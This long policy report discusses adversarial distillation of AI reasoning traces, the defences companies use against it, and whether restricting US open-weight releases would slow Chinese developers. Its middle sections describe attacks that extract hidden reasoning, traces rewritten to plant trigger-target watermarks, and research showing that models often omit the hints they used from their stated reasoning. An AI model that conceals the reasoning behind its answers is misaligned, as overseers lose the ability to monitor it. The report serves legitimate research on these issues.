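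OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. In an experiment on coding and defensive security work, OpenAI fine-tuned student models on either exact traces or high-level summaries, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning. O'Shei reports that the students trained on exact traces did better, but does not say by how much.

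OpenAI's design is more realistic than fine-tuning alone because it adds reinforcement learning. The advantage of full traces lasted through a light round of reinforcement learning, but a frontier developer would do far more, and by Beren's argument the advantage should then fade. Estimating follower lag requires knowing how much extra training the students with summaries need to catch up.

Both companies have an interest in showing that their hidden reasoning is valuable, and both chose the student models and the tests. But no one else has unlimited access to their full traces, so an outsider could not easily have run either experiment. The results agree, at least in direction, with the independent work on websites and word problems that a copier learns more from full traces, though how much more depends heavily on the task.

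### How well the defences hold

Anthropic's October estimate of a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data rests on early evidence. Specifically, the company said the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's figure comes from its own simulated attacks. Its testers' attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

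The 0.2% applies to reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a news brief written by an AI model, adds a figure for reasoning about the current request and reports that OpenAI used six attacker models.

| Who measured | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on real traffic | Reasoning tokens that distillers harvested, with the old level set at 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
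| OpenAI, in internal tests | Successful extraction of reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, in internal tests | Successful extraction of reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A copier would use whichever route works best, so OpenAI's improvement is smaller than the headline suggests. The best route used to succeed 54.0% of the time and now succeeds 0.9% of the time, a 60-fold fall instead of the 270-fold fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. To collect a million traces at those rates, a copier would once have needed about

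1,000,000 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.9 million requests,

and would now need

1,000,000 ÷ 0.009 ≈ 111 million.

Even 111 million requests is fewer than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July. But a copier whose requests fail 99% of the time would be much easier to spot than one whose requests look normal, and the company being copied can close the copier's accounts long before they yield a million traces.

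An average across six attacker models is a poor guide to how well the best attacker does, and a copier needs only one method that works. OpenAI also trained its models to resist extraction attempts, so some of the improvement may apply only to attacks that resemble those OpenAI already knew about. A fairer test would let outside specialists design new attacks after OpenAI had finished its defences.

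Anthropic's figure has the advantage of describing real copiers, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, reports the claim as a cut of up to 99%, while the article's description refers more cautiously to "suspected" extraction. If some copiers switched to an undetected method, Anthropic's count would fall even if they extracted just as much. Copiers may also have moved to another company's models, in which case Anthropic's success would not lengthen follower lag.

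If a copier can harvest much less reasoning, the delay depends on how quickly it can make up the lost performance another way. A campaign that used to collect enough traces in six weeks would need 60 weeks at a tenth of the old rate, and more than 11 years at a hundredth. No developer would wait that long if it could instead do more reinforcement learning, train on the summaries, or take full traces from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1. The delay is therefore no longer than the quickest of these substitutes takes, which could be weeks or months for the 8.6 points lost in Anthropic's experiment.

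Copiers can also ask a model to write an explanation. In the campaign Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An explanation written afterwards probably leaves out many of the false starts and corrections in the original trace, but it still gives a student model steps to imitate. Anthropic has built detectors for such prompts, but it can't refuse them all because teachers, students and programmers often ask for explanations too.

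### Showing traces that teach badly

Some academics have tried to keep traces visible while making them poor training material. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model normally picks each token according to its own probabilities. Under this method, it favours tokens that would make a student worse. In simplified form,

new weight of a token = P(token) × exp(λ × harm),

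where "harm" is an estimate of how much the token would damage a student that trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The estimate comes from a small stand-in student, since the company does not know which model the copier is training.

Suppose a teacher is choosing between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the less likely word has a harm score 10 units higher and λ is 0.1, its weight rises to 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, while the other's stays at 0.6. The teacher would then choose the originally less likely word about 64% of the time. Over thousands of tokens, these choices make the trace less useful for training a copier, but they also move the teacher's output away from what it would normally have written.

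Libon and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 word problems. At moderate strengths, the method lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Few companies could sell a model that had lost that much accuracy. A commercial model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would answer only 72 correctly after a 20% drop.

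The protection was also fragile. Some of the altered traces contained repetitive passages, and when Libon's team cleaned these up before training, the student recovered a significant part of its lost accuracy. The cleanup required no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence. Hartman and colleagues point out that altered traces often contain nonsense or sudden changes of subject, so a copier can use a small model to discard the bad ones.

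Trace rewriting avoids much of the damage to the teacher. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher finish its trace and answer, then had a second model rewrite the trace so that it still read well but was poor training data. They improved the rewriting instructions by trial and error, keeping those that most harmed a set of stand-in students. The best version reduced a student's accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's stayed the same or rose. The effect was larger on stronger students, which would be useful against frontier developers if the pattern held for much larger models.

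The 61.3% is the best result, and it was measured against a copier who trains on whatever the teacher sends. Real developers filter their data. Ma's team also assumed the copier used a single teacher, while many Chinese developers use several. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of such defences, treats its own measurements as upper limits because it tested only a naive copier. *The Distillation Game* also criticises testing against naive copiers, and proposes testing defences against students that give more weight to the most useful traces. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, since a company that rewrites a 5,000-token trace has to generate roughly 5,000 more tokens.

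Ma's team also used rewriting to plant a watermark. The second model adds an association between a trigger and a target to the traces, and a student trained on them learns to respond to the trigger with the target. The researchers could then detect the copying by questioning the student, with almost no false alarms. This might be more valuable than making the student worse. For instance, a watermark in Kimi K3 would have let anyone with the weights check the White House's accusation against Moonshot. A copier that knew about the watermark could try to remove it, for example by having another model paraphrase the traces.

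Altered traces also have a drawback that summaries don't, because customers may mistake them for the model's real reasoning. A programmer trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file would be better off with no trace than with one that a second model had designed to mislead. Hartman's team tries to limit the damage by deleting a few influential sentences instead of rewriting everything. But its method starts with the sentences in which a model plans, expresses doubt or checks its work, which are among the most useful for finding mistakes.

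### Costs to developers

When the companies tighten these defences, they lose payments from some copiers, but customers bear most of the other burdens. Preserved thinking affects developers whose software edits a conversation while it is under way, and many of them have an honest reason to do this. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent that works for hours has to replace old messages with a shorter version (compaction). Anthropic considers compaction the most common reason developers have to change their software. Other programs add reminders to earlier messages or change the list of tools halfway through a task.

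A developer can keep such software running by letting the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Claude then loses its earlier reasoning and may have to redo it. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens and advises against it as a permanent setting. In a hypothetical case, an agent normally writes 100,000 tokens per task, which costs $2.50 at Claude Opus 4.6's price, and dropping the blocks adds 30%. The developer would pay another 75 cents per task, or $7,500 a month for 10,000 tasks. An increase of that size would give most developers a reason to rewrite their software.

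Anthropic also restricts moving a session, or its reasoning, from a more advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards. This makes it harder to save money by having an expensive model plan a task and a cheaper one finish it. Developers can still pass on the plan as ordinary text, but not the hidden reasoning behind it.

Anthropic says it still supports the legitimate uses. It offers its own compaction feature and a way to change tools during a conversation, both in test versions, along with guides for moving to each model. It argues that unedited conversations are cheaper and faster because the API can reuse its earlier work on the text. People who use Claude Code or the Claude website don't need to change anything. These answers are reasonable for developers who can adopt Anthropic's tools, but less helpful for those who want the same software to work with several companies'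 models, since each company now has its own rules about what may change.

Safeguards that look for copying will sometimes block honest requests. Anthropic charges for blocked requests when the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. At a rate just under that limit, a company that sends a million honest requests a month would pay for nearly 1,000 that were blocked. Most companies could tolerate that if the errors were spread evenly, but they probably aren't. In February, Anthropic listed three signs of distillation: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training a model. A university team testing Claude on 50,000 similar mathematics problems would show all three.

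Hiding reasoning also makes debugging harder. O'Shei complains that users pay for the hidden tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, and a developer who sees it can stop an agent before it does damage. For example, an agent might wrongly decide that a customer's backup folder is a duplicate and can be removed. The full trace might show this mistake several steps before the deletion. With the reasoning hidden, the developer may find out only when the agent issues the command.

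A summary might omit the belief. Hartman's team warns that compressing a trace can introduce errors and obscure key logical steps. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring approval before an agent deletes or sends anything, since these actions remain visible. But approvals slow the agent down and don't reveal why it went wrong.

Encryption does protect developers, who often share records of their sessions. The thinking blocks in those records can contain private information that the developers cannot see. Anthropic now ties each block to an account on its newest models, so a stranger who finds a shared record cannot use another account to extract that information.

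### What outside researchers can no longer study

Safety researchers read reasoning traces to see whether a model reveals misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test or hiding a mistake, before it answers. They also need to know how often a model misbehaves without any sign of it in the trace. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by putting hints in test questions and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Anyone could have tried to reproduce that result because both models showed their reasoning, but an outsider would need Anthropic's help to repeat the test on Claude Fable 5.2.

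Summaries are poorly suited to this work. A hundred-word summary of a 5,000-token trace could easily omit a single sentence about faking a test result. A researcher who found no misbehaviour in the summaries would not know whether the model had behaved well or the summariser had left out the evidence.

Researchers can still study the full reasoning traces of open-weight models, including R1. The strongest of these are mostly Chinese, so American restrictions push outside research on reasoning towards Chinese models, much as the terms of service push start-ups towards Chinese teacher models. Findings about R1 may not hold for larger, differently trained American models, which companies are asking the public to trust.

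In 2024, OpenAI gave a safety argument for hiding reasoning. If customers read every trace, a company would feel pressure to train the model to make its reasoning polite and presentable, and the model might learn to leave out whatever looked bad. A company that keeps the trace to itself can leave it unpolished and monitor it for signs of trouble. This is a good argument for hiding reasoning from customers, but not from independent researchers, who would also prefer the unpolished version. Hiding the traces also means the public has to rely on the company's own account of what it found.

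More recently, the companies have argued that copied models spread dangerous skills without the original safeguards. Anthropic cites Zhipu's alleged copying of cyber skills, and OpenAI tested exact traces on coding and security work because of the same concern. If traces teach those skills much better than summaries do, publishing the traces for everyone would be hard to defend. But a model trained on summaries also learns some of those skills, so hiding the traces only reduces this danger.

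Neither argument rules out giving vetted researchers access to full traces. A team that studied 10,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each would receive 50 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 65 billion in the earlier estimate for MiniMax's campaign. The companies could supply the traces under a contract and, if they are worried about leaks, keep them on a computer they control. Some risk would remain, because even a small set of traces can be useful for training, but it would be tiny next to the risk from the traffic that the companies already struggle to police.

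## Would fewer US open-weight releases slow Chinese developers?

Refusing customers, closing accounts and hiding a model's reasoning only work while a company keeps the model on its own servers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and read all of its reasoning. Some US politicians have therefore tried to give the government power to limit publication. A limit might have delayed Chinese developers by a few months in 2024, when the strongest downloadable models were American, but it would do little to slow them now that the strongest ones are Chinese.

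### Proposals since 2024

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024). According to the committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), the bill would have let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, require licences for exporting certain AI systems.

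People disagreed about whether that included open-weight models. McCaul said the bill would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open ones, as reported in WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. But SC Media, summarising a Reuters report, said the bill would remove obstacles to regulating open models. Civil-liberties groups warned in a letter published by the ACLU (2024) that the Commerce Department could use the bill to ban people from putting AI systems online. They had reason to worry, because a sponsor's assurance would not have bound the officials who later used the power. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), and it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

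In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It advised the government to collect evidence and keep the ability to respond quickly if a specific danger appeared.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the first US export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This was presumably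 because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and in July 2026 BIS was still not enforcing the control on weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Senator Josh Hawley went much further with a bill in January 2025. It would have banned the export of AI technology to China and the import of Chinese AI technology, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Critics feared it could make it a crime for Americans to publish a model or download one of DeepSeek's. The bill has not become law. The administration took the opposite position in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, leaving developers to choose between open and closed release and directing the government to support open models.

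In 2026 most debate about bans concerned Chinese models, and several proposals would encourage American open-weight releases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. After a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China recommended building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American open-weight models.

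Safety law could still limit open-weight releases. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two other new proposals would let the government block dangerous models. If these powers covered open-weight models, officials could refuse the open release of a model that they might have allowed through an API.

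### Why published technology falls outside export controls

US export regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. This exception, section 734.7, is much older than open-weight models. The practical reason for it is that a licence requirement cannot stop a Chinese company from downloading something already on the internet.

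The exception also exists partly because of First Amendment concerns, according to the Harvard Law Review. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that the code was speech and the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

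Model weights are harder to treat as speech than code is, because a programmer can learn an idea from reading encryption code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. For example, courts have required film censors to decide quickly and to defend any ban before a judge. A similar duty for licensing officials would make it harder for them to block a model by never answering the application.

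Because the diffusion rule exempted open weights, a US company that could not freely send the weights of its largest closed model to a developer in Beijing could still post them online for that developer to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that gaps like this undermine the whole system of controls. Just Security replies that controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation.

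Limits on open-weight releases must apply before publication to be effective, because the developer loses control of the model afterwards, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In June 2026, the Commerce Department was able to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two models because Anthropic held the only copies. The same order would have achieved nothing if thousands of people had already downloaded the models.

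### What Chinese developers took from American weights

Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. At first they were of limited use in Chinese because the model's vocabulary had fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so it split most characters into several pieces. Within two months, a group of Chinese researchers had added 20,000 Chinese tokens and continued training the model on Chinese text. They got a usable Chinese model without paying for the original training run.

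Other Chinese developers copied LLaMA's design and trained their own weights. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, released Yi-34B in November 2023, and outside programmers soon noticed that it had LLaMA's architecture with some parts renamed. 01.AI restored the names and said it had trained the model from scratch. DeepSeek's first language model also largely followed LLaMA's design. Meta had described that design in a paper, so withholding only the weights would not have stopped either company from copying it.

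By 2024 Chinese developers could replace American weights fairly cheaply. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which it released that December, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 57 days.

A ready-made base model of the same quality would have saved DeepSeek's team less than two months of computing on that cluster. It might also have saved some of the research and failed experiments before the final run, which are not counted in the 2.8 million hours.

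The best-known military case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues. ChatBIT answered questions and helped process military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not switch the model off, and it dismissed Llama 2 as a single, outdated version. If Meta had withheld Llama 2, the researchers would probably have used another base model. By 2025, Reuters was finding DeepSeek's models in Chinese military tenders.

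There is much less public evidence about newer US releases. DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs within about six weeks of Llama 3.3's release in December 2024, but the resulting model was a smaller by-product of R1 and did not help build it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, was potentially more useful as a teacher model because, unlike OpenAI's closed models, it shows its full reasoning, which anyone can collect without an account. It is unknown whether a leading Chinese developer has gained much from these reasoning traces.

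### What is there to withhold now?

American developers used to dominate open-weight releases. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, gave a timeline of key releases up to August 2026, which is sorted below by the developer's country.

| Year | US | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2026, to August | 0 | 4 | 0 |

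Choosing the key releases takes judgment, but Chinese open-weight models also lead American ones on benchmark scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using release dates and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind closed models.

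The 84-day difference is the time closed American models took to improve from about Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. It does not mean that Chinese developers reached Ergo's level 84 days before Amazon did. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December, so Chinese developers could download a higher-scoring domestic model at least 27 days before Ergo came out.

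These dates give a rough ceiling on how much time an American release can save a Chinese developer in reaching a given level of capability. If U is the date of the American release and C is the date on which Chinese developers would have reached the same level anyway,

maximum saving = C − U, or zero if C comes first.

| American open-weight release | Chinese model at about the same level | Maximum saving |
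|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) or DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Two to five months |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | None |
| Hypothetical: Fable 5.2's weights, published on its release | None yet; perhaps three months later at the current lag | About three months |

The range for Llama depends on which Chinese model counts as a match. It may also be too low, because Alibaba and DeepSeek could study Llama while developing their own models and might have needed longer without it. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release, much closer than Ergo. A limit on US open-weight releases probably had its best chance of noticeably slowing Chinese developers in 2024.

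A single index can hide particular strengths. Amazon (2026) published results, mostly from its own tests, for Ergo and several competitors. The table gives the percentage scores of five open-weight models, including Muse Spark Open from Meta and Beam from the US start-up Reflection AI.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Ergo (US) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Muse Spark Open (US) | Beam (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
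| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 42.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA (automation) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Amazon's private test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 26.4 |

Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost seven points on the private test, whose tasks come from Amazon's businesses. Amazon kept this test's data out of Ergo's training, so the result is some evidence that public benchmarks overstate Kimi's abilities. But Amazon would also be expected to build a model that suits its own work. A Chinese developer could use Ergo as a free teacher for such tasks without risking a ban. That could be worth some effort, but much less than a better base model would be.

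Training data may be more useful to a Chinese developer than model weights. Lambert notes that Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. A developer with a stronger model has no reason to switch to Nemotron, but it can still train on Nvidia's data. If Beren is right that the bottlenecks are varied practice problems and reliable checks, publishing those would help a developer that is behind more than publishing the weights of another model that isn't the best available. A limit that covered only weights would still let US companies publish data, problems and checks.

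Just Security similarly argued in an August 2026 article that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

### When a limit would matter

A limit would start to affect follower lag if a US company published a model clearly better than China's best, which could happen. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, whose Beam model is well behind Ergo on all four tests above. If the congressional committees get the competitive American alternative they want, the US government will have helped create the kind of release a limit is meant to prevent.

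Even then, the three-month ceiling for a model like Fable 5.2 applies only to reaching that model's level. A Chinese developer that started from the model's weights could spend the saved time on its own next model and generate as many full reasoning traces as its chips allowed. Repeated frontier releases would therefore help Chinese developers much more than a single release would.

The government could decide which planned open releases need review by using the test in the diffusion rule's second exemption, which compared a closed model with the best open-weight model available anywhere. Ergo would pass because anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the weights of Fable 5.2 would need review. The threshold would rise each time a Chinese developer released a better open-weight model, so officials would not have to keep guessing how many computing operations make a model dangerous.

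An overall score would miss a model that is mostly ordinary but has one dangerous skill. For example, a model of Ergo's general ability that was unusually good at designing chips could help China with its scarcest input. Chinese open-weight models are already strong at cyberattacks, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment where Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Keeping a weaker American model off the internet would not deprive China of these skills. It might still be sensible to withhold a model that would help criminals or terrorists everywhere,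 but the reason would be safety rather than follower lag.

American weights would also matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. Moonshot and Alibaba would still have their own models, but smaller Chinese developers would need other open models to build on. They could still use models from companies such as France's Mistral, which a US rule on publication would not cover unless the US government persuaded other governments to join.

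### Withholding research papers

Followers get a finished model from published weights and can learn how to build one from a published paper. A company can publish either without the other. Meta published both for Llama. In 2017, Google published the paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Neither American nor Chinese developers would have got far without it.

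A good paper mostly saves failed experiments. Suppose a developer has ten plausible ideas for improving its training, only one of which works, and testing each takes its chips a week. Testing them in random order, it would need

(10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 weeks

on average to find the right one. A paper that identifies the idea cuts this to a week for confirming it. The saving is greater for a developer that is short of chips, since it can run fewer tests at once. In principle, then, withholding methods could slow Chinese developers more than withholding second-best weights.

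American companies have been publishing less about their AI research for commercial reasons. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

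OpenAI withheld its training methods for both GPT-4 and o1, but Chinese developers appear to have caught up with o1 much faster. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 for 14 months. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without revealing the model's full reasoning, and by Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 matched it 130 days later. OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning and that letting the model think for longer improved its answers. Knowing that this approach worked may have been most of what DeepSeek's researchers needed. Neither case isolates the effect of secrecy, since GPT-4 was also very expensive to train, and OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek copied its models' outputs.

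Methods also stop being secret over time, because researchers change jobs and several teams often have the same idea at about the same time. A six-month delay would slow a Chinese developer only if its researchers had not worked out the method before the delay ended, and by Raschka's measure Chinese developers now match whole models in about three months.

The government would find it hard to impose such delays on everyone. Export regulations exempt fundamental research intended for publication, and a 1985 presidential directive makes classification the normal way to restrict federally funded research that needs protection. Companies can keep their own methods secret, but this makes recruiting harder because many researchers want to publish. American developers also read Chinese papers. Many American teams have adopted GRPO, a less compute-intensive reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek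 published, and US developers would lose out if Chinese companies responded to American secrecy by publishing less.

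## What would the United States lose by holding back open weights?

Limiting American open-weight releases would also take models away from American companies, researchers and allied governments. The best public evidence of how companies use open-weight models is a joint report that the Republican chairmen of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The report covers Chinese models, so it shows what users choose when American ones are missing or not good enough.

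### What the House committees found

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months on the investigation. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), one aim was to learn whether US strategy leaves American companies choosing between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also reviewed internal evaluations, received classified briefings and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics.

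The committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance companies want. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released its stronger Ergo model 11 days later, so the ranking is out of date.

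Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". OpenRouter's data provide broader evidence. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens requested by OpenRouter's American customers in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These customers are used to comparing models, so they may use more open-weight models than the average company. But the data leave out models that companies run on their own machines.

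*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold |
| US | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
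| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold |

Downloads are a rough guide to use, because an automated test can download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank can download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Still, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose just as sharply, from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

The two chairmen urged President Trump to build up an American alternative by giving developers of US open-weight models access to federal computing resources and having government agencies use their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. That comparison looks exaggerated given what DoorDash told the committees. The company, which had deployed 25 Chinese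 model families in a significant way, said it could replace most of them almost immediately. Replacing one embedded in a larger system would take up to six months.

### Why Airbnb uses Qwen

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on service providers' computers in the United States. One helps run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because the model was good, fast and cheap, and that the company used OpenAI's latest models less in production.

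Airbnb has not disclosed how much it saves. Suppose each summary takes 3,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At Claude Opus 4.6's prices, that costs two cents, so a year's summaries would cost

250,000 × 365 × $0.02 ≈ $1.8 million.

*Model Panic*, by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, puts Zhipu's GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. If Qwen were similarly cheap, Airbnb would pay about $365,000 and save nearly $1.5 million compared with using Opus. That saving is tiny for a company with more than $11 billion in annual revenue, and a small closed model would also be much cheaper than Opus.

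Control probably matters more to Airbnb than the saving. With the weights, it can train the model on its own past cases, choose which computers process guests' conversations and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. A good enough American open-weight model would offer the same control. If US companies stopped releasing such models, Airbnb would have to give up some of that control or stay with Qwen.

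Anysphere had an even stronger reason to want weights. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, by further training a base model from Moonshot, and the owner of a closed model would not have given it the weights to do that. The public learned of Moonshot's role only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Chinese companies don't earn much directly when American companies use their free models. The American companies also benefit from these models. But the United States loses the influence and business that come with supplying the models others build on.

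### Builders, researchers and allies

Developers who download a model often adapt it to a new language or task and publish the result. Others write software that runs it faster. Each addition makes the original more attractive to the next developer. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes this feedback loop as central to the spread of Chinese AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analysed 1,981 American and Chinese models, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were adaptations by the community.

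China's share of new adaptations rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Alibaba can study what people build on Qwen and use the best ideas in its next model. But American developers can study the same public work, and nobody seems to have measured how much the original developer gains.

Developers still adopt good American models quickly. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. This is some of the best evidence that the United States would lose potential users by holding back American models. Nvidia would also lose chip sales. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the company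 supports open models partly because demand for its chips grows as more people run models.

Researchers need weights for experiments that an API does not allow. With the weights, they can examine a model's internal activations, alter parts of it to see what changes, and archive a copy so that someone else can repeat the study years later. A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it before anyone has checked the results of studies that used it.

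*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used language models between 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight family in 2026. Qwen appeared in 22% of them and Meta's Llama in 8.6%, down from 12% for Llama a year earlier.

Much of Qwen's lead comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% used other open-weight models. Researchers outside China therefore still depend more on non-Chinese open-weight models than on Chinese ones, and they would lose the most if American releases stopped. Their loss would grow over time, because they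 could keep the old versions of Llama but would have no new American models to study.

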